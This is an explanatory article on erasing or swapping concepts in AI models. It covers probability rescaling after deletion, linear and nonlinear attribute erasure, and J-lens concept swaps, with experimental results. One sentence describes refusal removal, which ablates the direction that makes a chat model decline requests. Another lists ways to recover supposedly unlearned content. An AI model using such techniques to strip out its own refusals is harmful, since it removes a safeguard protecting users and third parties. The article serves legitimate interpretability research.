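# Erasing a concept from an AI model without putting another in its place

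## What a model does once a concept is removed

Concept erasure is the deliberate removal of one piece of content from a trained AI model. That content may be a fact, an artist's style, a body of hazardous knowledge, or a habit such as declining dangerous requests. Developers attempt it because privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their data, publishers sue over copyrighted text, and some knowledge is too dangerous to give every user. Researchers usually change the finished model rather than retrain it without the unwanted material, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A deliberate change to a finished model, aimed at one concept or behaviour, is called an *edit*.

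Deletion often works in the narrow sense that the model stops producing the deleted content. The model may instead answer with something closely related, something made up, an older default, or broken text.

### From weights to words

A language model continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The vocabulary includes a token for stopping, which also gets a probability.

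The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has many small processing units connected to the units of the next layer, and the strength of a connection is called a *weight*. Training adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, so that the model makes fewer mistakes, and they stay fixed afterwards. The *activation*, which is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position in the text, varies with the input.

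A list of several thousand numbers also marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to vary, at least roughly, along a line in that space, which researchers call a *direction*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the strength of a concept as $\langle v, r \rangle$, the total from multiplying each number in the direction $v$ by the matching number in the activation $r$ and adding up the results. A large total means that the concept is strongly present. Zhao also warns that this measure can track a concept the model does not use, in which case erasing the direction may not change the output.

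From the last activation the model computes one score for each token, the *logit* $z_i$. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because of the sum in the denominator, the probabilities always add up to one. Most of the trouble with deletion starts there.

### Editing the weights or editing the run

An editor can change either a model's stored weights or its activations. Changing the weights alters the file, so every later copy of the model carries the change. To change the activations, the editor leaves the file as it is and adds a few lines of code that alter them each time the model runs. This code may add a direction, which researchers call steering, or remove one, which they call *ablation*. Ablation usually sets the activation's component along the direction to zero or to an average.

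The difference between steering a model and editing its weights is smaller than it sounds. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the basic step of a layer, which turns an activation $h$ into $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of constants stored with them. Steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $m$, giving $Wh + b + mv$. Adding $mv$ to $b$ once and saving the file gives the same result. Changing the table by $\Delta W$ is different because the effect, $\Delta W h$, depends on the input.

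The methods differ in who can undo the edit. If extra code makes the edit during the run, a person who holds the original file can run it without that code. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", class interventions during the run as external filters because the learned information is still in the weights. A weight edit can also leave the information in place and change only how it reaches the output.

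### Where the probability goes

A language model must always output something, so an edit that deletes an answer shifts its probability to the other possible outputs. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model will produce it only if those tokens are likely enough. An image generator doesn't choose from a vocabulary, but it too produces a picture for every prompt.

As an invented example, suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "the" 0.10, "Rome" 0.05, and everything else together 0.05. An editor who wants the model to answer "Rome" deletes "Paris". The remaining probabilities add up to 0.20, so rescaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each by five. "The" now has 0.50, "Rome" has 0.25, and the rest have 0.25, so the most likely next word is "the" rather than "Rome".

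This is ordinary rescaling, and Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, derive it from the softmax formula. If an edit lowers only the logit of the target token $t$, the ratios between all the other tokens stay as they were, and as $p_t$ falls towards zero each survivor ends up at

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}$$

where the probabilities on the right are those from before the edit. The runner-up inherits the largest share. Which token was the runner-up depends on the model's earlier training, and the editor's wishes do not enter into the formula anywhere.

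To get "Rome", the editor also has to raise Rome's logit. In the invented example, adding about 2.5 to it multiplies Rome's weight in the sum by twelve. The table shows the result of each operation alone and of both together.

| Next token | Before | Delete "Paris" | Raise "Rome" | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
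| everything else | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Raising "Rome" alone does not make it the top answer either, because "Paris" still ranks higher. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran an experiment like the one in the deletion column on five real language models. When they removed one concept from the activations, the answer for its intended replacement reached the ten most likely tokens in only 3.7 to 5.4 percent of trials.

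In a real edit, tokens share weights, so a change that lowers one logit will usually move others too, and the ratios need not hold. Still, the measured pattern is close to what the formula predicts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, sampled answers from a model before editing it, sorted them by likelihood, and tracked each group's probability while training the model to make a target answer less likely. At first the probability moved to answers that were already likely, which were mostly rewordings of the target. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. Under gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, the effect faded later, but only because the updates grew so aggressive that they wrecked the model. Under a gentler method, negative preference optimisation, the effect persisted.

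### Six outcomes

Six terms distinguish these results. A phone that still has a dentist's old number saved under "Dentist" can illustrate all of them.

*Removal* means that the model no longer uses or produces the target content. It is like deleting an entry from a phone when no copy survives, so that a search for it finds nothing.

*Suppression* means that the target content stops appearing in outputs, but the model still stores it and it can return. From outside, the two outcomes can look identical. In the Paris example, a model that gives "Paris" a zero at one position may still write "the city of Paris" three words later. According to Yoon and colleagues, earlier studies recovered supposedly forgotten content by paraphrasing questions, asking them in other languages, training the model a little further, and even by quantization, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision.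 The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of its three levels of forgetting, where a defence holds only against someone who questions the model in the standard way and has no access to its weights.

*Installation* means writing in the intended new content so that the model uses it, as when the owner types in the new number and the phone dials it. The old number may still sit beside the new one, as "Paris" did when the editor only raised "Rome". *Replacement* means that the old content is gone and the intended content is in its place, so the phone has one entry with the right number. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a method that overwrites facts supports a claim of removal only as far as somebody has tested for what is left of the old association. For the same reason, Che and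 Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure installation and removal in separate experiments, and find models that do well on one and badly on the other.

In *substitution*, the model produces content nobody asked for in place of what the edit removed. It is like deleting the dentist from a phone's contact list, tapping the same spot out of habit, and calling a former colleague who has moved up one line. The call still goes through. Substitution is easy to miss because a fluent wrong answer passes any test that only checks whether the old answer is gone.

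*Corruption* is damage to the model itself, in which its outputs become incoherent or unrelated abilities suffer. It is like deleting one contact from a phone and finding that half the remaining names now ring strangers. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues edited a small Llama model to forget facts about invented authors. When they asked it what one author's parents did for a living, it kept repeating the word "always". All three standard forgetting scores were zero, a perfect result on those measures. Corruption also comes in degrees. Xu, Wu and colleagues varied the strength of several kinds of edit, to weights and to activations. Each time, the model was best at writing coherent, relevant answers with almost no intervention, and got worse as the edit got stronger. They illustrate severe corruption with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

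These outcomes can occur together. An edit may suppress an answer, substitute another and do some damage elsewhere, all at once.

### Failure depends on the aim

Whether any of this counts as failure depends on the editor's goal. An edit that leads the model to output "the" has failed if the goal was "Rome", but it may have fully succeeded if the goal was only to stop the model from outputting "Paris".

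Even the instruction "stop saying Paris" doesn't settle what else the model should forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They see this as a policy question that no property of the model can answer. They propose keeping the term "machine unlearning" for one well-defined aim, which is to make the edited model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained without a set of data that the editor names. The model trained without that data is the *reference model*.

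A model that had never read about the capital of France would still guess when asked for it, and might well guess "Rome". If the aim is to match the reference model, such a guess is correct and a flat refusal is not, even though the refusal would score better on a test that penalizes words shared with the old answer. Under a different aim, the same guess can count as a substitution.

The proposal is hard to carry out because training a reference model costs as much as training the original, and for many requests nobody can say which data to leave out. Xu, Du and colleagues note that a fact or an ability may come from unknown records. The overview *SoK* (2025) defends suppression on similar grounds, as the more pragmatic choice where full erasure is hard to guarantee and may make the model less useful. That seems reasonable for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and wants it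 to stop repeating a private address. It is much less reasonable for a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone can then look for what the edit left behind.

Researchers have encountered the difference between deleting a concept and replacing it in six main kinds of edit, which have different aims. Attribute erasure removes a property, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations so that later stages cannot read it, and aims only at removal. Concept swaps exchange one idea for another partway through a computation, and fact editing rewrites a stored association, so both aim at replacement. Image-concept erasure stops an image generator from drawing a style, an object or a person, and many of its methods also name an *anchor*, the concept the generator should produce instead. Unlearning targets a body of text or knowledge and, in the strict sense, aims to match the behaviour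 of the reference model. Refusal removal ablates the direction that makes a chat model decline requests, and the model then writes whatever it would have written if it had not refused.

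## Removing an attribute from a model's internal representation

Attribute erasure has the clearest mathematics of any kind of concept erasure, because the editor starts with labelled examples. Suppose a company runs short biographies through a language model and trains a classifier to predict each person's profession from the activations. The activations also encode gender, which the company doesn't want the classifier to use. If every biography is labelled by gender, the editor can compute the average activation for each gender and see where the two averages differ.

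### Zero, the mean, or the other class

Let $h$ be an activation and $v$ a direction of length one along which the attribute varies, so that $\langle v, h \rangle$ is the activation's component along it. Write $\mu$ for the average of all activations, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the averages of the two classes. An editor can set the component to zero, set it to its overall average, or move the whole activation by the difference between the classes:

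$$h_{\text{zero}} = h - \langle v, h \rangle v$$

$$h_{\text{mean}} = h - \langle v, h - \mu \rangle v$$

$$h_{\text{shift}} = h + (\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Each activation has two numbers, the two axes are uncorrelated, and half of the items belong to each class. The classes differ only on the first axis, where class A averages 6 and class B averages 2. The overall average on that axis is 4, which is also the threshold of a classifier for the attribute. The editor now changes the class A item (7, 1).

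| Operation | Result | What the classifier makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 1) | strongly B |
| Set to the overall mean | (4, 1) | neutral |
| Shift by −4 | (3, 1) | an ordinary B |

Setting the first axis to zero puts every item on the B side of the old classifier's threshold. The threshold is 4, so the edited items are further below it than the average B item, which is at 2. An editor who meant to delete the attribute has accidentally marked every item as B. A new classifier trained on the edited items cannot tell the classes apart, because all the items have the same value on this axis. But the old classifier still uses the threshold of 4, and the later layers of a language model likewise still use weights learned before the edit.

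A model's activations need not average zero along a direction, so *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a chat model's refusals with a linear function plus a constant. Shifting, which researchers also use to swap intermediate answers in multi-step reasoning, works even when the average isn't zero. But the editor must know which class an item belongs to, because the same shift would turn an average B item's 2 into −2.

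### What LEACE guarantees

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), derived the smallest edit that hides an attribute from every linear classifier. After the edit, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess that ignores the activation. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual training objectives for classifiers.

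The guarantee is provably equivalent to a much simpler condition, that all classes have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation. If those activations are equal, scores can still vary from item to item, but their average is the same for every class, and a convex loss penalises the useless variation.

The edit itself is

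$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average $\mu$ from the activation $x$. The matrix $W$ then stretches the space so that the activations are uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions. The projection $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the stretching. The result is subtracted from the original $x$. In the two-number example the axes are already uncorrelated, so LEACE turns (7, 1) into (4, 1), just as mean replacement does. With correlated axes and two classes, LEACE still moves each item parallel to the line joining the class averages, but the distance also depends on the item's other coordinates.

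The guarantee holds whatever constant the editor adds afterwards, because adding the same amount to every activation keeps the class averages equal. Zeroing therefore passes the test as well as mean replacement does, even though it made the old classifier label everyone B. LEACE uses the mean because that minimizes the average squared change. In the example, zeroing increases that average by 4² = 16.

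Two edits with the same guarantee can affect a model very differently. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models, then measured how many bits each model needed per byte of text, where fewer is better. LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's figure from 0.69 to 1.73. SAL, an older method that has no mean term and does not adjust for correlations, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone. Removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage from LEACE and SAL was not just a result of deleting directions. Because SAL differs from LEACE in two ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mean term.

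The researchers also tested LEACE on the biography problem, using activations from BERT, an older language model. Afterwards, linear classifiers could recover gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

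### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of the A items sit at 0 and half at 8, while every B item sits at 4. Both classes average 4, so LEACE removes nothing, but distance from 4 still separates them perfectly.

Real activations contain plenty of structure of this kind. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to activations that four image models had computed from photographs of faces. They scored classifiers by how often they ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because class averages from a sample are only estimates. Small neural networks, which can combine the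 numbers nonlinearly, scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new faces, so checking only the linear classifier on the fitting data would have wrongly suggested that the attribute was gone.

Erasure is harder when the attribute correlates with something the editor wants to keep. A study by He and colleagues examined chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11 percent of those without. LEACE gives the two groups the same average representation, so any linear score for the diagnosis must also have the same average in both, despite this large difference. A linear classifier's performance score for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

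Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could also still rank tube status with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. He and colleagues proved that linear erasure cannot avoid this conflict. If the two labels correlate and the diagnosis stays linearly readable, equalising the overall averages must leave a difference within at least one diagnosis group. Their alternative equalises the averages inside each diagnosis group. It brought the diagnosis score back to 0.865, with tube status still detectable at 0.767. The editor still has to decide which inferences count as part of the attribute. Here, equalising within diagnosis groups was the better choice because it kept most of the useful information, though it hid the tube no better.

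### Checking with a new probe

Researchers often ablate a direction to test whether a model uses an attribute. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's activations, then remove the probe's direction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model does at its task. Researchers take a small drop to mean that the model doesn't need the attribute. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests whether this procedure removes the attribute at all, using small models that track properties such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones or how deeply brackets nest.

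Ablating the direction a probe uses mostly doesn't remove the attribute from the representation. After the ablation, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one model and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. In 58 of 60 runs, it ended within 0.02 of its starting value. An example with two coordinates shows why. Suppose an activation stores the same binary value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can use the second.

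This is consistent with LEACE, which would remove a different direction. The class averages in this example are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference between them runs diagonally, and removing that diagonal makes the averages equal in both copies. A probe's weights show one way to read an attribute but don't necessarily cover every place where the model stores it.

Jiang's own remedy is to remove the probe's direction, train another probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. Since removing many directions can hurt any model, Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. On the odd-or-even task, Pythia (160 million weights) lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance and Mamba (130 million) lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for the random directions. Earlier results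 from removing a single direction had suggested that these models hardly needed the attribute.

For Pythia on the bracket task, the control of deleting random directions already caused a drop of 0.418, so a large drop there is much weaker evidence about the attribute. Even on the odd-or-even task, results varied widely between training runs, and at this model size only 4 of 16 erasures reduced the probe to chance within the limit of 256 directions. Belrose and colleagues had also found that the repeated method removed more than necessary, deleting 360 dimensions to remove parts of speech from BERT when LEACE deleted only 17.

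One of Jiang's smaller models, a four-layer Mamba, gave the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514, practically chance, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Perhaps it stored the answer nonlinearly. Either way, making an attribute unreadable to linear probes at one layer did not stop the model from solving a task that depends on it.

### Staying near natural activations

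Even the neutral result (4, 1) can cause problems. If the A items cluster around 6 and the B items around 2, hardly any real input produces a 4, so training has not prepared the later layers for it. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) proposes keeping edits within the region that natural activations occupy. It assumes that this region is a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that moving off the surface is likely to disturb other information in the activation.

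The method trains a small neural network to predict the attribute and computes which change to each activation would most affect the prediction. It then finds each activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. The edit uses only the part of the change that lies along these directions, and limits each step to a fraction of the typical distance to the neighbours. The method repeats this process many times, periodically training a new network, because removing the most obvious trace of an attribute can expose another.

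Avitan and colleagues ran 119 tests on text and images. In the 39 text tests, which covered 13 language models and three attributes, they allowed each method to lower accuracy by at most one percentage point on a second task it was not meant to affect. After LEACE, a new nonlinear probe still beat the simplest guess by 19.1 points on average, and adding MANCE reduced that margin to 1.5 points.

A version without the neighbour constraint, but with a similar average step size, leaked 5.7 points and stayed within the damage limit in only 20 of the 39 tests. The best constrained version leaked 1.6 points and stayed within the limit in 33. This is decent evidence that the constraint itself helps, not only the nonlinear probe. But for each text attribute the researchers measured damage on only one other task, such as profession for gender, so they would have missed harm to anything else.

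### Turning one concept into another

Replacing class A with class B is a different mathematical problem from only removing A. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) showed in *MidSteer* how the two problems relate. They first proved that the ordinary deletion formula, which sets a component to zero, is the same as LEACE when the activations average zero and have equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction. The two-number example does not meet that condition, because its average on the first axis is 4.

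For switching, let $s$ be the vector of covariances between the activations and the concept to remove, and $t$ the same for the concept to install. If the activations meet the condition just described, the smallest edit that puts the second concept's covariance in place of the first's simplifies to

$$h' = h + \frac{\langle s, h \rangle}{\langle s, s \rangle}\,(t - s)$$

This edit removes however much of $s$ the activation contains and adds the same amount of $t$. Setting $t = 0$ only deletes $s$, while setting $t = -s$ gives a reflection, which turns A into B but also B into A. Earlier methods for switching concepts used the reflection, so when the input already contained B, the concept the editor wanted, they turned it into A.

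Gaintseva and colleagues demonstrated this on SDXL, an image generator, by turning horses into motorcycles in its pictures. The scores in the table measure how well the pictures match the word "motorcycle".

| Edit | Prompts for a horse | Prompts for a motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| Reflection with LEACE's corrections | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 |

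All three edits turn horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer leaves existing motorcycles unchanged. Text models behaved similarly. When the researchers asked a model edited with the ordinary reflection for a short story about a motorcycle, it wrote about an old stallion called Max.

Results with vaguer concepts were more mixed. In SDXL, switching from violence to peace cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 and raised the peace score from 71.8 to 94.0. In the chat version of Llama-2-7b, switching from toxicity to helpfulness at five times the theoretical strength lowered toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 but did not measurably increase helpfulness, which stayed at 0.117.

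They also tested plain deletion by applying LEACE to the concept of a horse in Llama-2-7b. Another model graded from 0 to 10 how much the resulting text was about horses. At strength 1, where the guarantee applies, the grade was 8.5, compared with 8.6 without the edit. The grade fell to 0.2 only at strength 3, which also lowered the grade for text about cows from 8.4 to 3.3. In the two-number example, strength 3 would move the A item from 7 past the mean to −2, which is even more strongly B than zeroing made it. So the setting that stopped the model from writing about horses was no longer erasure in LEACE's sense. The side effects depend on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same strength lowered the horse grade to 0.6 but left the cow grade at 8.3.

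### Erasing and steering with one network

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, get both operations out of one network. An encoder $e$ turns an activation $x$ into a code $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct the activation from that code plus the attribute's value $c$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises any statistical dependence between $z$ and $c$. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code can leave it out and still keep everything else. The code is the erased version of the activation. To switch the attribute, the editor runs the decoder with a new value $c'$:

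$$x' = d(e(x), c')$$

Simai and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, this erases the attribute so completely that even nonlinear classifiers can't recover it. The attribute must be statistically independent of everything else in the activation, and different combinations of attribute and remaining content must always produce different activations. The reconstruction and the independence of the code must also be perfect. The first assumption fails for gender and profession, which correlate in real biographies. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of the assumptions did only small damage.

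Exact switching also requires the assumption that the remaining content has no hidden symmetry. Suppose an activation records only gender and whether a person is left-handed or right-handed, and that left- and right-handedness are equally common. The encoder could then give left-handed women the same code as right-handed men. The code would contain no information about gender, and the decoder could reconstruct everybody perfectly from the code and the gender. But switching a left-handed woman's gender would produce a right-handed man. If only a tenth of people were left-handed, this code would be rare among women and common among men, so it would reveal gender and training would penalise it.

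On BERT's activations for biographies, the network reduced a gender classifier to roughly chance while keeping profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 56 and 61 percent for two versions of the previous best nonlinear method. Its advantage in steering was smaller. Simai and colleagues used the decoder to make text from Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, and at normal strength the toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed vector to the activations lowered the score to 0.076, with slightly less fluent text. At triple strength, the decoder method lowered toxicity to 0.018, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86, and the text drifted further from the topic of the prompt.

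## Swapping the hidden middle step of a two-step question

Some questions require working out a concept that they never name. For example, a language model can complete the sentence "The boundary around an object whose gravity traps light is called the" by working out that the object is a black hole and then recalling that a black hole's boundary is the event horizon. The words "black hole" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gong and colleagues used sentences like this to test deleting a concept separately from adding one. While the model ran, they deleted the hidden concept, added a different one, or did both, and then checked which answer the model gave.

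The test is unusually clear because the editor knows in advance what answer a successful replacement should produce. In an invented example, the new concept is an animal cell. The boundary of an animal cell is its membrane, so after a successful swap the model should complete the sentence about gravity and light with "membrane", even though the editor inserted only the concept of the cell.

### Finding the concept

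Deleting a concept from an activation requires knowing the concept's direction. The attribute-erasure methods got their directions from labelled examples. Gong and colleagues instead built on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions, the researchers took a thousand passages of text and calculated how a tiny change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the activations at the end of the model, at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged the results into a table of numbers,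 $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation $h$ by this table gives a rough forecast of the final activation, which the model's own last step turns into probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the table of weights the model uses to compute its logits, and "norm" is a rescaling it applies first. The most probable tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say. The method averages over many passages because a single passage may use a concept in an unusual way, and only the tendency they share is useful as a general direction.

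For the sentence about the black hole, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But "black" could also be the start of "black coffee", so Gong and colleagues made directions for whole phrases. They asked the model to remember a phrase, followed it with a neutral sentence about Paris, and recorded how the phrase changed the activations during that sentence. As a check, they split each of 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a direction from the pieces. In at least 98 percent of cases, this direction was closer to the J-lens direction of the original word than to that of any other word in the set.

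### Deleting, adding, and doing both

The experiment used 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of fact, such as a boundary, but about different hidden concepts. The researchers edited each prompt's run in turn, with the other prompt as its partner, which made 2,400 trials for each of five models. The edit was

$$h' = h - d\,\langle h, v_C \rangle v_C + a\,\beta\, v_D$$

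where $v_C$ is the direction of the original concept, $v_D$ is the direction of the partner concept, and both have length one. The numbers $d$ and $a$ are switches that turn deletion and addition on (1) or off (0). Deletion set the original concept's component to zero at the last 12 positions of the prompt. Addition wrote in the partner concept at only the last two to four positions, depending on how many tokens its name has. The strength $\beta$ is the one the model itself produces when it reads the partner's prompt. For comparison, the researchers also added random directions at matching strength, without deleting anything.

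The table shows the percentage of trials on Llama-3.1-8B in which each answer was among the ten most likely continuations. The last column follows from the other three by subtraction.

| Edit | Old answer | Partner's answer | Partner's answer without the old one | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random direction | 89.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Delete only | 33.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 65.2 |
| Add only | 38.7 | 39.6 | 22.2 | 39.1 |
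| Delete and add | 17.2 | 45.5 | 38.2 | 44.6 |

Deletion removed the old answer from the top ten in about two thirds of trials, but the partner's answer appeared hardly more often than after adding a random direction. As the formula implies, the edit does not depend on the partner when $a$ is zero, because $v_D$ drops out. For example, deleting "black hole" produces the same probabilities whether the intended new answer is an animal cell's membrane or a castle's moat.

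Adding the partner concept without deleting the original leaves the black hole in the activation at full strength, so the later layers receive two concepts and can work out an answer for each. Both answers were in the top ten in 17.4 percent of the add-only trials, compared with 7.3 percent when the researchers also deleted the original. Still, adding the partner often pushed the old answer out without any deletion. Adding random directions of the same strength rarely did, so the partner concept competes with the old one rather than just disturbing the model.

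Gong and colleagues call it a clean swap when the partner's answer is in the top ten and the old answer is not. These are the percentages of clean swaps in all five models:

| Model | Random direction | Delete only | Add only | Delete and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 22.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 31.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 24.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 |
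| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 54.9 | 59.0 |

Deletion alone worked about as well as a random direction in every model. As part of a full replacement, it raised the clean-swap rate by 16 percentage points in the smallest model but by only about 4 in the largest, where addition accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Qwen3.6-27B was the only model whose top ten still included the old answer more often (31.8 percent) than the partner's answer (27.6 percent) after both operations. The method also did worst on this model when it only had to read the hidden concept, so perhaps the method's directions fit this model poorly, though Gong and colleagues don't explain the result. The choice of directions clearly matters, because clean swaps fell to between 1.4 and 9.8 percent across the models when they made the same replacement with directions from an older method, Template Lens.

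### What comes out after deletion

In 65.2 percent of delete-only trials, neither answer was in the top ten. These are the most interesting trials here, but we can learn little from them because Gong and colleagues recorded the ranks of only the two answers. The model may have named the boundary of some other object, which would be substitution, or it may have produced nonsense, which would be corruption. Even when the researchers deleted one concept and added another, neither answer was in the top ten in 44.6 percent of trials. In most of the failed replacements, therefore, the old answer had dropped out of the top ten and something unrecorded had taken its place.

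It is also hard to tell how much of the old answer's decline came from losing this particular concept, because the random control adds a direction but never deletes one. Jiang's experiments with probes included random deletions as a control, and in one task those alone did considerable damage. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not form the hidden concept in every trial. It might sometimes get from the description to the answer by another route.

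An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives a partial idea of what a model falls back on when a concept is deleted and not replaced. At every position in a text, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparing those for words the model was already likely to write next. In the strongest version, which covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, but in the researchers' examples its continuations were plausible in general and no longer reflected what the passage implied. Because this edit removed ten concepts at a time, deleting just one may have a different effect.

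Deleting a concept can even make the model mention it more often. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 63 descriptions that hinted at something without naming it, such as croissants and the Louvre for France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Deleting the direction for "France" from some of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was asked for a different country, the same deletion made it about five times as likely to say "France". Apparently the model needs the concept in those layers to avoid it. Deleting the direction from later layers, closer to the output, made "France" less likely under both instructions.

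### From spider to ant

Gurnee and colleagues also replaced one concept with another by exchanging the two in a single operation. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

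The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the edit would be supplying the answer itself. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

On 50 two-step questions, the intended answer ranked first after the swap in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Ranking first is a stricter standard than ranking in the top ten. But the success rates don't show which edit is better, because the models were different and these hidden concepts were all single tokens, while those of Gong and colleagues had two to four.

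A good replacement should also work for more than one question. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes applying the same swap, replacing France with China, to four prompts. The model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. A larger test used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap put the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers.

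When these swaps failed, the model usually kept its original answer. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. One possible reason is that the swap writes in only as much of the new concept as there was of the old one, so an activation with little "spider" in it gets little "ant". Gong and colleagues avoid this by taking the strength of the new concept from its own prompt.

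Replacement can also work for some uses of a concept and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An evaluator who asked only for the name of the language would have concluded that the replacement was complete.

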